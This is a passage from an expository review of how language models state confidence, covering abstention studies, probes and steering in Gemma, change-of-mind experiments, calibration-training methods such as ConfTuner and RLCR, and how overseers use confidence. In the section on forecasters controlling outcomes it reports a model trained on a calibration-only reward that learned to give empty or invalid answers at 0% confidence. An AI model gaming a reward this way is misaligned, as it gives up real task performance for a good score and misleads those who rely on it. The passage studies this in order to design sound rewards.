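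After Kumaran controlled for correctness and token probabilities, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict whether the model would submit its answer or abstain. This is weak support for a separate readiness to commit, since controlling for a measure that contains little information will leave most of that predictive power intact. The models could also see their full reasoning both when they rated the answer and when they decided whether to submit it. If the reasoning included "I'm not certain about this step", that sentence could lower the rating and prompt the model to abstain, much as it would for an outside reader.

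### What Gemma's activations contain

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token just after its answer, where related experiments had found a stored assessment. At that token, Gemma had not yet seen the prompt about abstaining. One probe predicted whether the answer was right and reached an AUROC of 0.66. The other predicted whether Gemma would later commit to the answer and reached 0.94. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.64 and 0.95.

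Most of the information about the decision appeared only once Gemma had an answer to assess. At the end of the question, before the options, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.68. After the answer, the activations predicted the decision better than Gemma's two stated ratings and token probabilities combined, by about 0.12. A user who sees only the rating therefore misses much of the information the network will use to make the decision.

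The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising, because Gemma's later decision is an output of the same network, working on the same question and answer, whereas correctness depends on facts that the network may have wrong. If a model only estimated correctness and then applied a cutoff, its activations would still predict its decisions better than they predicted whether its answers were correct.

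Kumaran also reports that Gemma 4's answers form two clusters along the decision probe's direction. The smaller cluster holds 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma withheld. This suggests that Gemma had already sorted its answers into those it would submit and those it would withhold. But if the clustered answers include some used to train the probe, that training would account for some of the separation.

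In the steering experiment, Kumaran computed one direction from Gemma 4's stated confidence and another from its token probabilities, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Steering Gemma towards low confidence along what remained of the stated-confidence direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already rarely abstained. Steering along what remained of the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained. This causal evidence suggests that both kinds of confidence influence whether Gemma abstains.

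This direction came from activations recorded before abstention was an option, so unlike the direction in the earlier steering experiment, it did not already include the decision whether to abstain. Kumaran claims that the rating and the decision draw on the same internal state, not that writing "90%" causes a model to commit. Kumaran couldn't run a comparable test on Gemma 3, because its two directions were too similar to separate.

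### A disposition and a commitment

These studies show that models' ratings are connected to what the models do next. This is better evidence for the commitment reading than calibration could provide. But the decision–truth gap uses only the order of the ratings. Suppose one model submits every answer it rates above 30%, and another submits only those it rates above 95%. Their ratings predict their decisions equally well, although the first model will submit answers it rates as probably wrong, and the second will withhold answers it rates at 90%.

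Whether these decisions fit the stated confidence depends on how bad a mistake would be, and neither abstention study specified a penalty for errors. No real user received the answers, and the models gained or lost nothing. The standard prompt in Kumaran's paper only urged them to be "very careful". When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentences, GPT-4o's abstention rate on the factual questions fell from 72% to 35%. Changing the threshold may be a reasonable response to a warning, but the drop shows that a rating of "highly likely" does little to settle whether the user will see the answer.

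A disposition to submit an answer is also not enough for a commitment in van Fraassen's sense. A gambler who always bets on her lucky number has a firm disposition, and her excitement may predict her bets very well, but she hasn't taken a position that she could defend or that a good argument could persuade her to give up. A model's response to a challenge can show whether it has taken such a position, which a single choice between submitting and withholding an answer can't show.

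### Keeping or dropping an answer under challenge

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines when models change their minds. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's accuracy, and gave a final answer. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or offered no opinion. Gemma could see its first answer in half the conditions, and the researchers hid it in the other half. The researchers measured confidence by calibrated token probabilities, so the experiment tests whether Gemma stands behind its internal confidence rather than a stated number.

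The laws of probability determine how far the advice should move Gemma's confidence. Suppose Gemma gives its answer probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. The odds in favour of Gemma's answer become p(1 − a) to (1 − p)a. These are better than even only when p is greater than a, so Gemma should keep its answer if its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy. With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, for example, Gemma's confidence should drop to 0.63, and it should keep its answer.

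The table compares this rule with what Gemma did when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, advice that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, but Gemma usually changed its answer when such advice disagreed with it, unless its confidence was above 77%. Averaged over all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Agreeing advice changed it by almost exactly the right amount.

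When Gemma could see its first answer, it never switched without opposing advice, and it switched after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer gave it no new evidence about the city, but its confidence without any advice was 21 points too high on average. This overconfidence counteracted its overreaction to opposing advice. Under opposing advice, its final confidence was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden but only 9 points too high when it was visible. An evaluator who tested Gemma only with the answer visible might conclude that it weighs criticism fairly well.

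In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the substituted answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying what it saw. GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 also favoured answers they could see and gave too much weight to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview favoured its visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence because they had no access to its token probabilities.

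Higher initial confidence made Gemma less likely to change its answer, which agrees with both abstention studies. But Gemma also yielded to an adviser that had no useful information, and when it kept its answer, it did so partly because it was shown that the answer was its own. Neither behavior depended on the evidence in the way a commitment should.

These results also complicate Kumaran's claim in the later paper that token probabilities track the evidence while stated confidence tracks the readiness to commit. In the change-of-mind experiment, token probabilities rose when Gemma saw its own answer, although the evidence was the same. They were close to ideal only when Gemma saw neither its answer nor any advice. So token probabilities can also reflect a bias towards standing by an answer, depending on the prompt.

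The same bias may have enlarged the decision–truth gap. Kumaran's prompts present the answer as the model's own both when they ask for a rating and when they offer the chance to abstain. Chat models are more confident in answers presented as their own, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports increases of up to 26% in six open models. Presenting the model's answer as the user's made the models much less overconfident. If presenting an answer as the model's own raises both the rating and the willingness to submit, and does so more for some answers than for others, the two would be correlated for a reason unrelated to correctness. Researchers could test this by repeating the abstention experiment with each answer attributed to somebody else. A smaller gap would suggest that part of the gap Kumaran measured came from presenting the answers as the model's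 own.

### Bets on an answer

A bet can supply the penalty for wrong answers that the abstention studies lacked. In the first section's points game, that penalty was 4 points. If the penalty is k points instead, a model should accept the bet when its probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). An experimenter can raise k until the model declines. If its stated confidence is 80%, it should accept at k = 3, where the threshold is 75%, and decline at k = 5, where the threshold is 83%. Unlike the decision–truth gap, this tests the stated number itself as well as the order of the ratings.

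Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts as even-money bets (k = 1). The models' forecasts guided their choices even though they were too optimistic, which fits the abstention studies. But once Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to decline more contracts, its stated confidence poorly predicted which bets it would take. Because every contract had the same odds, it is hard to tell whether a model like this has privately lowered its estimate or become more averse to risk.

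Phase 4 of the first abstention study comes closer to varying the penalty for a wrong answer, since an instruction to answer only above 80% confidence suits a game with k = 4. GPT-4o was so cautious in that phase that it would have refused many bets that were favourable by its own token probabilities. However, the models were following an instruction and had nothing to win. Developers can also train models with rewards that make answering worthwhile only above a stated confidence threshold.

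### Whether the numbers fit together

Stated probabilities can also fail as a stance by breaking the laws of probability. In an earlier example, a model gave a probability of 0.8 that Fincher directed a film and, in another conversation, 0.4 that someone else did. If the model stands behind both numbers, it should be willing to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Fincher directed the film, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if he didn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the model would spend $1.20 to receive $1.

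Other consistency rules connect more than two claims. If a model is 90% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and 90% sure that he directed *Seven*, its confidence that he directed both must be between 80% and 90% to be consistent. A tester can check this without an answer key, so the method also works for moral questions and forecasts of distant events. However, the tester has to ask how likely each claim is to be true, rather than how likely the model is to answer correctly. The probabilities that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and that someone else did must add up to 100%, but a model can consistently predict a 90% chance of answering correctly whichever of the two it is asked about.

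Token probabilities for a list of options always pass the simplest of these tests, because they are calculated to add up to 1. Stated confidences are not constrained this way. The models that Kim and Kang tested often stated the same confidence for a right answer and a plausible wrong one, which fails the test whenever that confidence is above 50%, because the two then total more than 100%.

In Kumaran's paper, the non-reasoning models rated the same answers both in ten classes and from 0 to 100, so the two scales can be compared, as Ghosh and colleagues did with smaller models. On the factual questions, the rank correlation between the scales was 0.36 to 0.51 across models. On MMLU-Pro, it ranged from 0.46 for Qwen down to 0.03 for Gemma 3, whose two sets of ratings were practically unrelated. The scale also affected how well the ratings predicted decisions. On the factual questions, Qwen's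 ratings predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.88 on the numerical scale and 0.65 in classes, while Gemma 4's had AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.80. Even if each model has one underlying readiness to commit, how well its ratings convey that readiness to the user depends on the scale used in the prompt.

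## Training experiments for each reading

Researchers can train a model's stated confidence to work better as a self-prediction or as a commitment. To improve it as a self-prediction, they train the model to state a number that matches how often it is right. To improve it as a commitment, they reward the model for answering when its stated confidence is high enough and abstaining when it isn't. Current models' stated confidence already predicts their later decisions better than it predicts correctness, and most training experiments try to make it predict correctness better.

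### Learning from a record of accuracy

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using examples labelled with the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions. If GPT-3 got 60% of one type of multiplication problem right, every problem of that type was labelled 60%. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects that this treats all the questions in a group as equivalent. This is the reference class problem again, because an easy multiplication and a hard one in the same group would get the same label.

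A trainer can avoid grouping questions by sampling many answers to each one, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). In April 2026, Cacioli used this method to train Gemma 3 4B, which had stated near-maximum confidence in almost every trivia answer. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a target confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained Gemma on its own most common answer to each question, followed by the target. Cacioli had preregistered the design and the criteria for success.

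The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training Gemma to give wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, most with a confidence target of 95%, and almost no examples of low confidence. The AUROC of Gemma's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, so the project failed under its registered rules.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not part of the plan. On new trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. But the trained model nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%, so it had learned to separate its answers into two groups, but its stated confidence was too extreme for both.

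Gemma's accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the main cause, because accuracy fell just as far in the registered version, which excluded them. On MMLU, which Gemma was not trained on, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli changed the design after seeing it fail, so the revised version needs a fresh test.

A success rate also doesn't show whether a model's wrong answers agree with each other. Suppose a model names Sofia Coppola in all ten of its answers about *Fight Club*, and gives ten different wrong names for another film. Its success rate is zero on both questions, but it seems to hold a definite view only about *Fight Club*. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues) uses a training target called CogConf, which would be 25% for *Fight Club* and 0% for the other film. This shifts the target from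 forecasting success towards measuring the strength of the model's opinion.

Training on CogConf cut a Llama model's calibration error from 26.5 points to 7.5 on the two question sets it had trained on, while training on the plain success rate cut it to 10.2. For a Mistral model, the error fell from 27.3 points to 7.8 with CogConf and to 14.8 with the success rate. CogConf's lower error is odd, because a model that matched CogConf exactly would state 25% confidence on some questions it always gets wrong. CogConf may do better because its targets are easier to learn.

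### Scoring the number directly

*ConfTuner* needs no confidence labels, only a record of whether each answer was right. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the squared error of each number and averages these errors, weighted by the model's probabilities. Training changes the network to reduce this average. For example, if the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "50", the average is 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.64.

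If the true chance of being right is 66.7%, the average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "67". Li and colleagues prove that, in general, the best policy is always to write the available number nearest to the true chance. A fully trained model would therefore state the same number every time someone asked.

They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The table gives the calibration error on HotpotQA and the average error on four sets of questions the models had not trained on.

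| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Four other sets, before | Four other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Some of the improvement carried over to new questions, but much of it was lost, and on grade-school mathematics Qwen's error didn't change. When asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than models trained by other methods, which is some evidence that they learned more than how to use percentages.

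### When the forecaster controls the outcome

Unlike a weather forecaster, a language model can affect the outcome it predicts, so it could make its predictions more accurate by giving worse answers and predicting that they will fail. ConfTuner's penalty doesn't encourage this, because it applies to the confidence in an answer the model has already given. The danger arises in reinforcement learning, where the model produces many complete responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded responses more likely.

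Suppose a model's only reward is −(q − c)², where q is its stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns −0.25 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, the highest possible reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave this reward to a model that had already learned to answer well. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, achieving perfect calibration with 0% accuracy.

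One remedy is to let the reward change only the text about confidence, not the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel et al., 2025) does this and uses a capped logarithmic penalty. In the comparison that included CogConf, this method cut calibration error to 9.8 points for Llama and 15.3 for Mistral, and accuracy fell by a point or less.

Damani and colleagues' own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), also pays the model for being right:

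reward = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the squared error averages p(1 − p) + (q − p)², as the first section showed for the Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.36, one with a 30% chance has 0.09, and a deliberate error has 0. The model has no reason to give up accuracy for calibration, because the answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

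Other proper scoring rules may not have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that states confidence q scores 1 + ln q if it is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. An answer honestly stated at 50% confidence scores 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error stated at 0% scores 0. Deliberate errors score higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness shrinks this range but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

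Damani and colleagues tested the two penalties on a small guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one. Trained with the squared penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. Trained with the logarithmic penalty, it gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. The prompt had told the model it could do this if it was unsure, which may be why it learned to do so easily. On HotpotQA, where the prompt didn't include this option, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty didn't fall into this pattern and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the squared penalty.

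### How well calibration rewards work

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the documents needed to answer, so the model had reason to be uncertain. The model wrote out its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers.

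| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Six other sets, accuracy | Six other sets, ECE | Six other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness, then squared error on the confidence text | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
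| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training worsened calibration on other tasks and left the stated confidence no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR kept nearly all the accuracy and did better on both measures of confidence. The model trained with squared error on the confidence text had a low calibration error on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.53, so it had learned little more than its average success rate.

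The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of what might be wrong, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR's error on new tasks is still large, averaging 0.21, and it varies between tasks. On CommonsenseQA, where every version was right about 90% of the time, the ordinary model looked well calibrated because it states 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question. A single new dataset can therefore be a poor test of transfer.

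For the training on mathematics, the researchers first had the model imitate a stronger model's analyses of uncertainty, and then applied RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy outside mathematics dropped to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then entered an unrelated number as its answer. Adding a one-line instruction not to enter numbers when the question had nothing to do with mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%.

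Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same reward to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it only on mathematics. On very hard competition problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.71 for GPT-5. They then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. It could answer only about 6% of them, but the training raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 and cut its calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46.

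Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The ranking did transfer, but a model with an error of 0.46 is still highly overconfident. P(IK) had shown the same pattern on unfamiliar tasks.

They also tested the "critic", a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward. On the mathematics problems, the critic was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an error of 0.06 against 0.18. On SimpleQA it was worse, at 0.67 against 0.46. So a separate predictor isn't always the better source of confidence estimates when the questions change.

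Later work extends the RLCR reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Paying a model to commit

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models bluff because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". A guess can then only help. They propose putting a confidence threshold t in the question itself and scoring the reply as in the first section's points game, but with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer instead of 4. A model with probability p of being right expects

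p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, since its expected score is +0.2 points, while one that is 70% sure should abstain, since its expected score for answering is −0.2. Kalai and colleagues call following this rule at every threshold "behavioral calibration". It tests commitment, because it depends on whether the model answers or abstains and doesn't require a stated probability.

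Untrained models follow such rules poorly. In the abstention study described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues found that an extra point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the threshold Gemma was told to apply. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in the prompt, they almost ignored the threshold, and raising it from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

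#### Why the first attempt failed

Wu and colleagues tried to directly train a model to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. They picked a random threshold for each question, gave it to the model, and rewarded its responses using Kalai's rule. The model learned to abstain more, but it abstained about equally often at every threshold. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning so many different rules at once.

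He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in how the training method adjusts rewards. It compares several responses to the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. At t = 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At t = 0.9, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. The adjustment turns both sets of rewards into +1 and −1. This removes the heavier penalty, so training doesn't push the model to be more careful at 90% than at 50%.

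After dividing by the standard deviation, the threshold affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these were rare. He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by it. But the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds could then dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually multiplied all the payoffs by 1 − t as training went on, which turns them into 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best.

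With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, as t rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it abstained on rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. On competition mathematics, it adjusted to threshold differences as small as one percentage point, and did so up to 95%, although the training thresholds stopped at 90%. On obscure facts, even a 30-billion-parameter version missed its targets by 37 points on average.

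#### Decisions that depend on the wording

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer when the estimated chance that its answer was right was above a threshold, and to abstain otherwise. A program made these estimates using P(True), corrected with graded answers. The training examples used thresholds of 50% and 90%.

The result was erratic. At an unfamiliar threshold of 30%, OLMo answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. Training at four thresholds instead of two put the rates in the right order. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer more than 90% of the questions at a threshold of 75%, where they had previously answered 5% or fewer. A request for brevity doesn't change the penalty for a mistake, so the earlier abstentions can't have reflected a settled view of which questions were worth answering.

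A simple program did better than the trained models. It let OLMo answer every question and showed the answer only if the corrected P(True) was above the threshold. At a 75% threshold, the program scored 0.036 points per question under Kalai's rule, while the trained models scored about zero.

### One reward for both readings

A stated confidence can be turned into a decision at every threshold. If a model's output "Fincher, 90%" is a commitment, the model should give that answer at every threshold below 90% and withhold it at every threshold above. We can therefore calculate the statement's payoff across all thresholds, using the scaled payoffs of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one.

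With a stated confidence of q, the model answers at every t from 0 to q. Adding up its payoffs evenly over that range gives

right answer: ∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2

wrong answer: −∫₀^q t dt = −q²/2

RLCR's reward is 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Both are twice the totals above. At q = 0.9, for example, the threshold rewards add up to 0.495 if Fincher is right and −0.405 if he isn't, and RLCR gives 0.99 and −0.81. Doubling a reward doesn't change which stated confidence has the highest expected reward, so a trainer who wants accurate forecasts and one who wants the model to stand behind its answers at the right thresholds can use the same reward.

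The derivation also shows why RLCR doesn't encourage deliberate errors. A model that honestly states p answers at each threshold t below p, gaining p − t on average, and abstains at each threshold above p, earning 0. Its expected total is p²/2, which is never less than the 0 it would earn by stating 0% and never answering.

Wu and colleagues reached the same reward after their direct method failed. They averaged a rescaled version of Kalai's payoffs evenly over all thresholds and trained the model to state its confidence as a number. A program then withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below t. When they gave more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, they got a logarithmic reward, but one that rewards right answers enough that the model can't gain by making deliberate errors. Moon notes the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. A trainer who picks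 a scoring rule is therefore also choosing which thresholds matter most.

Because the ideal rewards agree, experiments can compare the two kinds of training fairly. He et al. trained some models to state a confidence with RLCR and others to decide for themselves at a stated threshold. They scored both by average payoff over ten thresholds, with a program making the decisions for the RLCR models. At 4 billion parameters, RLCR scored higher, 0.235 against 0.214 over all the questions. At 30 billion, the models trained to decide scored higher, 0.261 against 0.236. The RLCR model also wrote its confidence only in tenths, so a program using it would make the same decision at a threshold of 82% as at 88%.

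Moon's experiments allow a similar comparison because they used the same corrected estimates as targets for decisions and for stated confidence. Both kinds of training worked on Qwen2.5-7B. At a 75% threshold, which the decision training had not included, the trained decisions scored 0.088 points per question under Kalai's rule, and a program applying the threshold to the trained confidence scored 0.074. This small difference means little because each result comes from a single training run. Neither kind of training worked on OLMo, where two of the three versions trained to state a confidence gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. The choice of model clearly mattered more than the choice of reading.

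### Where one reward is not enough

The derivation covers one answer to one gradable question, and it assumes that something will use the stated number to decide whether to answer at each threshold. In Wu and colleagues' system, a program does this. The RLCR reward doesn't make the model itself decline a bet that is unfavourable at its stated confidence. Conversely, He and colleagues' model decides for itself but never states a number. A model trained in both ways might still say 90% in one conversation and abstain at a threshold of 60% in another, because neither reward depends on whether its stated confidence matches its decisions.

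A trainer could reward agreement between a model's stated confidence and its decision to answer. The trainer would also have to reward accuracy, because a model that always says 100% and always answers would get the full reward for agreement. Some agreement may also develop without a separate reward. Jang, Choi and colleagues, in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned models only to state a confidence, and found that the models began to write longer answers and check their work on questions where their confidence was low. Someone who took their own low confidence seriously would do the same, although checking an answer is different from deciding whether to commit to it.

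#### Numbers that fit together

A model that stated the right probability for every claim would obey the laws of probability. Real training falls short, and rewards that grade each answer separately don't directly penalise contradictions. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different one. Since only one can be right, the total should be at most 100%. After RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 100%, though by much less than after ordinary training.

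Wu and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a model to give a confidence for each step of a solution. They could grade only the final answer, so they multiplied the steps' confidences and based the reward on the product. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of ten steps in a wrong solution. The product is about 11%, so the model receives almost no penalty, even though 80% is far too high for the step that contains the mistake. Replacing the product with the lowest step confidence pushed the model to mark its weakest step and raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.74 to 0.79.

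#### Holding firm under pushback

The threshold payoffs and the RLCR reward apply only to the model's initial response, so neither trains it to handle a user's objection. A trainer could add a turn in which a simulated user objects without giving a reason, then ask the model for its confidence again and apply the RLCR reward to both numbers.

What the model learned would depend on which answers the simulated user objected to. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 answers that it marks 80%. If the user objects to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the model is right on 40 of the 50 challenged answers. The best second report is still 80%, so the reward favours keeping the original figure. If the user objects to all 20 wrong answers and only 20 of the right ones, the model is right on half of the challenged answers. The same reward then teaches it to drop to 50% after any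 objection, because an objection is now evidence of error even though the user gives no reason.

Rewarding only steadiness would be simpler, but a model could earn the reward by never changing its mind. The training would also need objections that contain good reasons, so that the model learned how much to change its confidence in response.

#### Questions without an answer key

None of these rewards applies to the first section's example of a model that is 90% sure about a moral claim, because c is undefined without an answer key. Forecasts of distant events can eventually be graded, but too late for the grade to be useful.

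Some parts of commitment can still be trained. A trainer could penalise a model when its probabilities for a moral claim and its denial don't add up to 100%, or when its advice doesn't match the view it has stated. But a model that gave 50% to every claim and its denial would pass the first test, and one that held a foolish view consistently could pass both. To reward a 90% that is well founded, the trainer would have to judge the model's reasons, which would partly train the model on the trainer's moral views.

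## What overseers need from a stated confidence

An overseer is anyone who decides what happens to a model's answer, such as a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis or a company that lets software send some answers straight to customers. What the overseer needs from a stated confidence depends on the decision and on how people interpret the confidence.

### How people read a model's confidence

Most users never see a model's token probabilities and seldom ask for a numerical confidence, so they judge an answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately people do this, using 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read answers to 40 questions, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

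When people read the models' ordinary explanations, the people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right, which participants who were used to easier questions had little way of knowing. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

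In another experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal confidence. People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. These models are several generations old, but the effect of length depends on readers as well as models.

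Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, asked online workers to score hedged sentences from 0 to 100. For each level of confidence, they set an acceptable range of one standard deviation either side of the most reliable workers' average score. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 scores fell within these ranges, although about two-thirds would have if everyone had scored like the reliable workers. Carelessness caused some of the scatter, since some workers gave 100 to sentences that refused to answer.

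When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to hedge whenever it was unsure, its hedges were as informative as its stated numbers on one set of questions, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both. On two other sets, the numbers scored higher by 0.13 and 0.14. An overseer who wants to apply a threshold should therefore ask for a number.

People also treat a confident speaker as having made a commitment. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, gave participants the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but after learning that the advice was wrong, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. In other experiments, participants who had chosen an adviser for confidence lost more trust in that adviser after wrong advice than participants who had chosen one for competence.

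Vullioud and colleagues argue that this penalty gives listeners a reason to believe confident people, because someone who will lose trust over a mistake has a motive to be careful. They studied human speakers, but a language model's confident wording can be just as persuasive, even though the model usually keeps no memory of losing a user's trust. Users who judge a model's confidence as they would a person's may therefore trust it too much.

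### Deciding whether to accept, check or escalate an answer

Suppose that checking an answer costs $1 and always finds and corrects any error, while an undetected error costs $10. If the chance of error is e, accepting the answer unchecked costs 10e dollars on average. Checking is cheaper when 10e is greater than 1, so the overseer should check whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%.

To apply this rule, an overseer needs a self-prediction, because the total cost depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right. An overseer who trusts that number will accept them all, expecting 5 errors at a cost of 50. The 30 actual errors will cost 300, while checking every answer would have cost 100. These costs are the same whether or not the model would have defended its answers.

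Escalation adds another threshold. Suppose a missed error costs 10, a quick check costs 1 but catches only half the errors, and a specialist costs 3 and catches them all. If e is the chance of error, the quick check costs 1 + 5e on average, including the errors it misses. Accepting the answer unchecked is cheapest when e is below 20%, the quick check is cheapest between 20% and 40%, and the specialist is cheapest above 40%.

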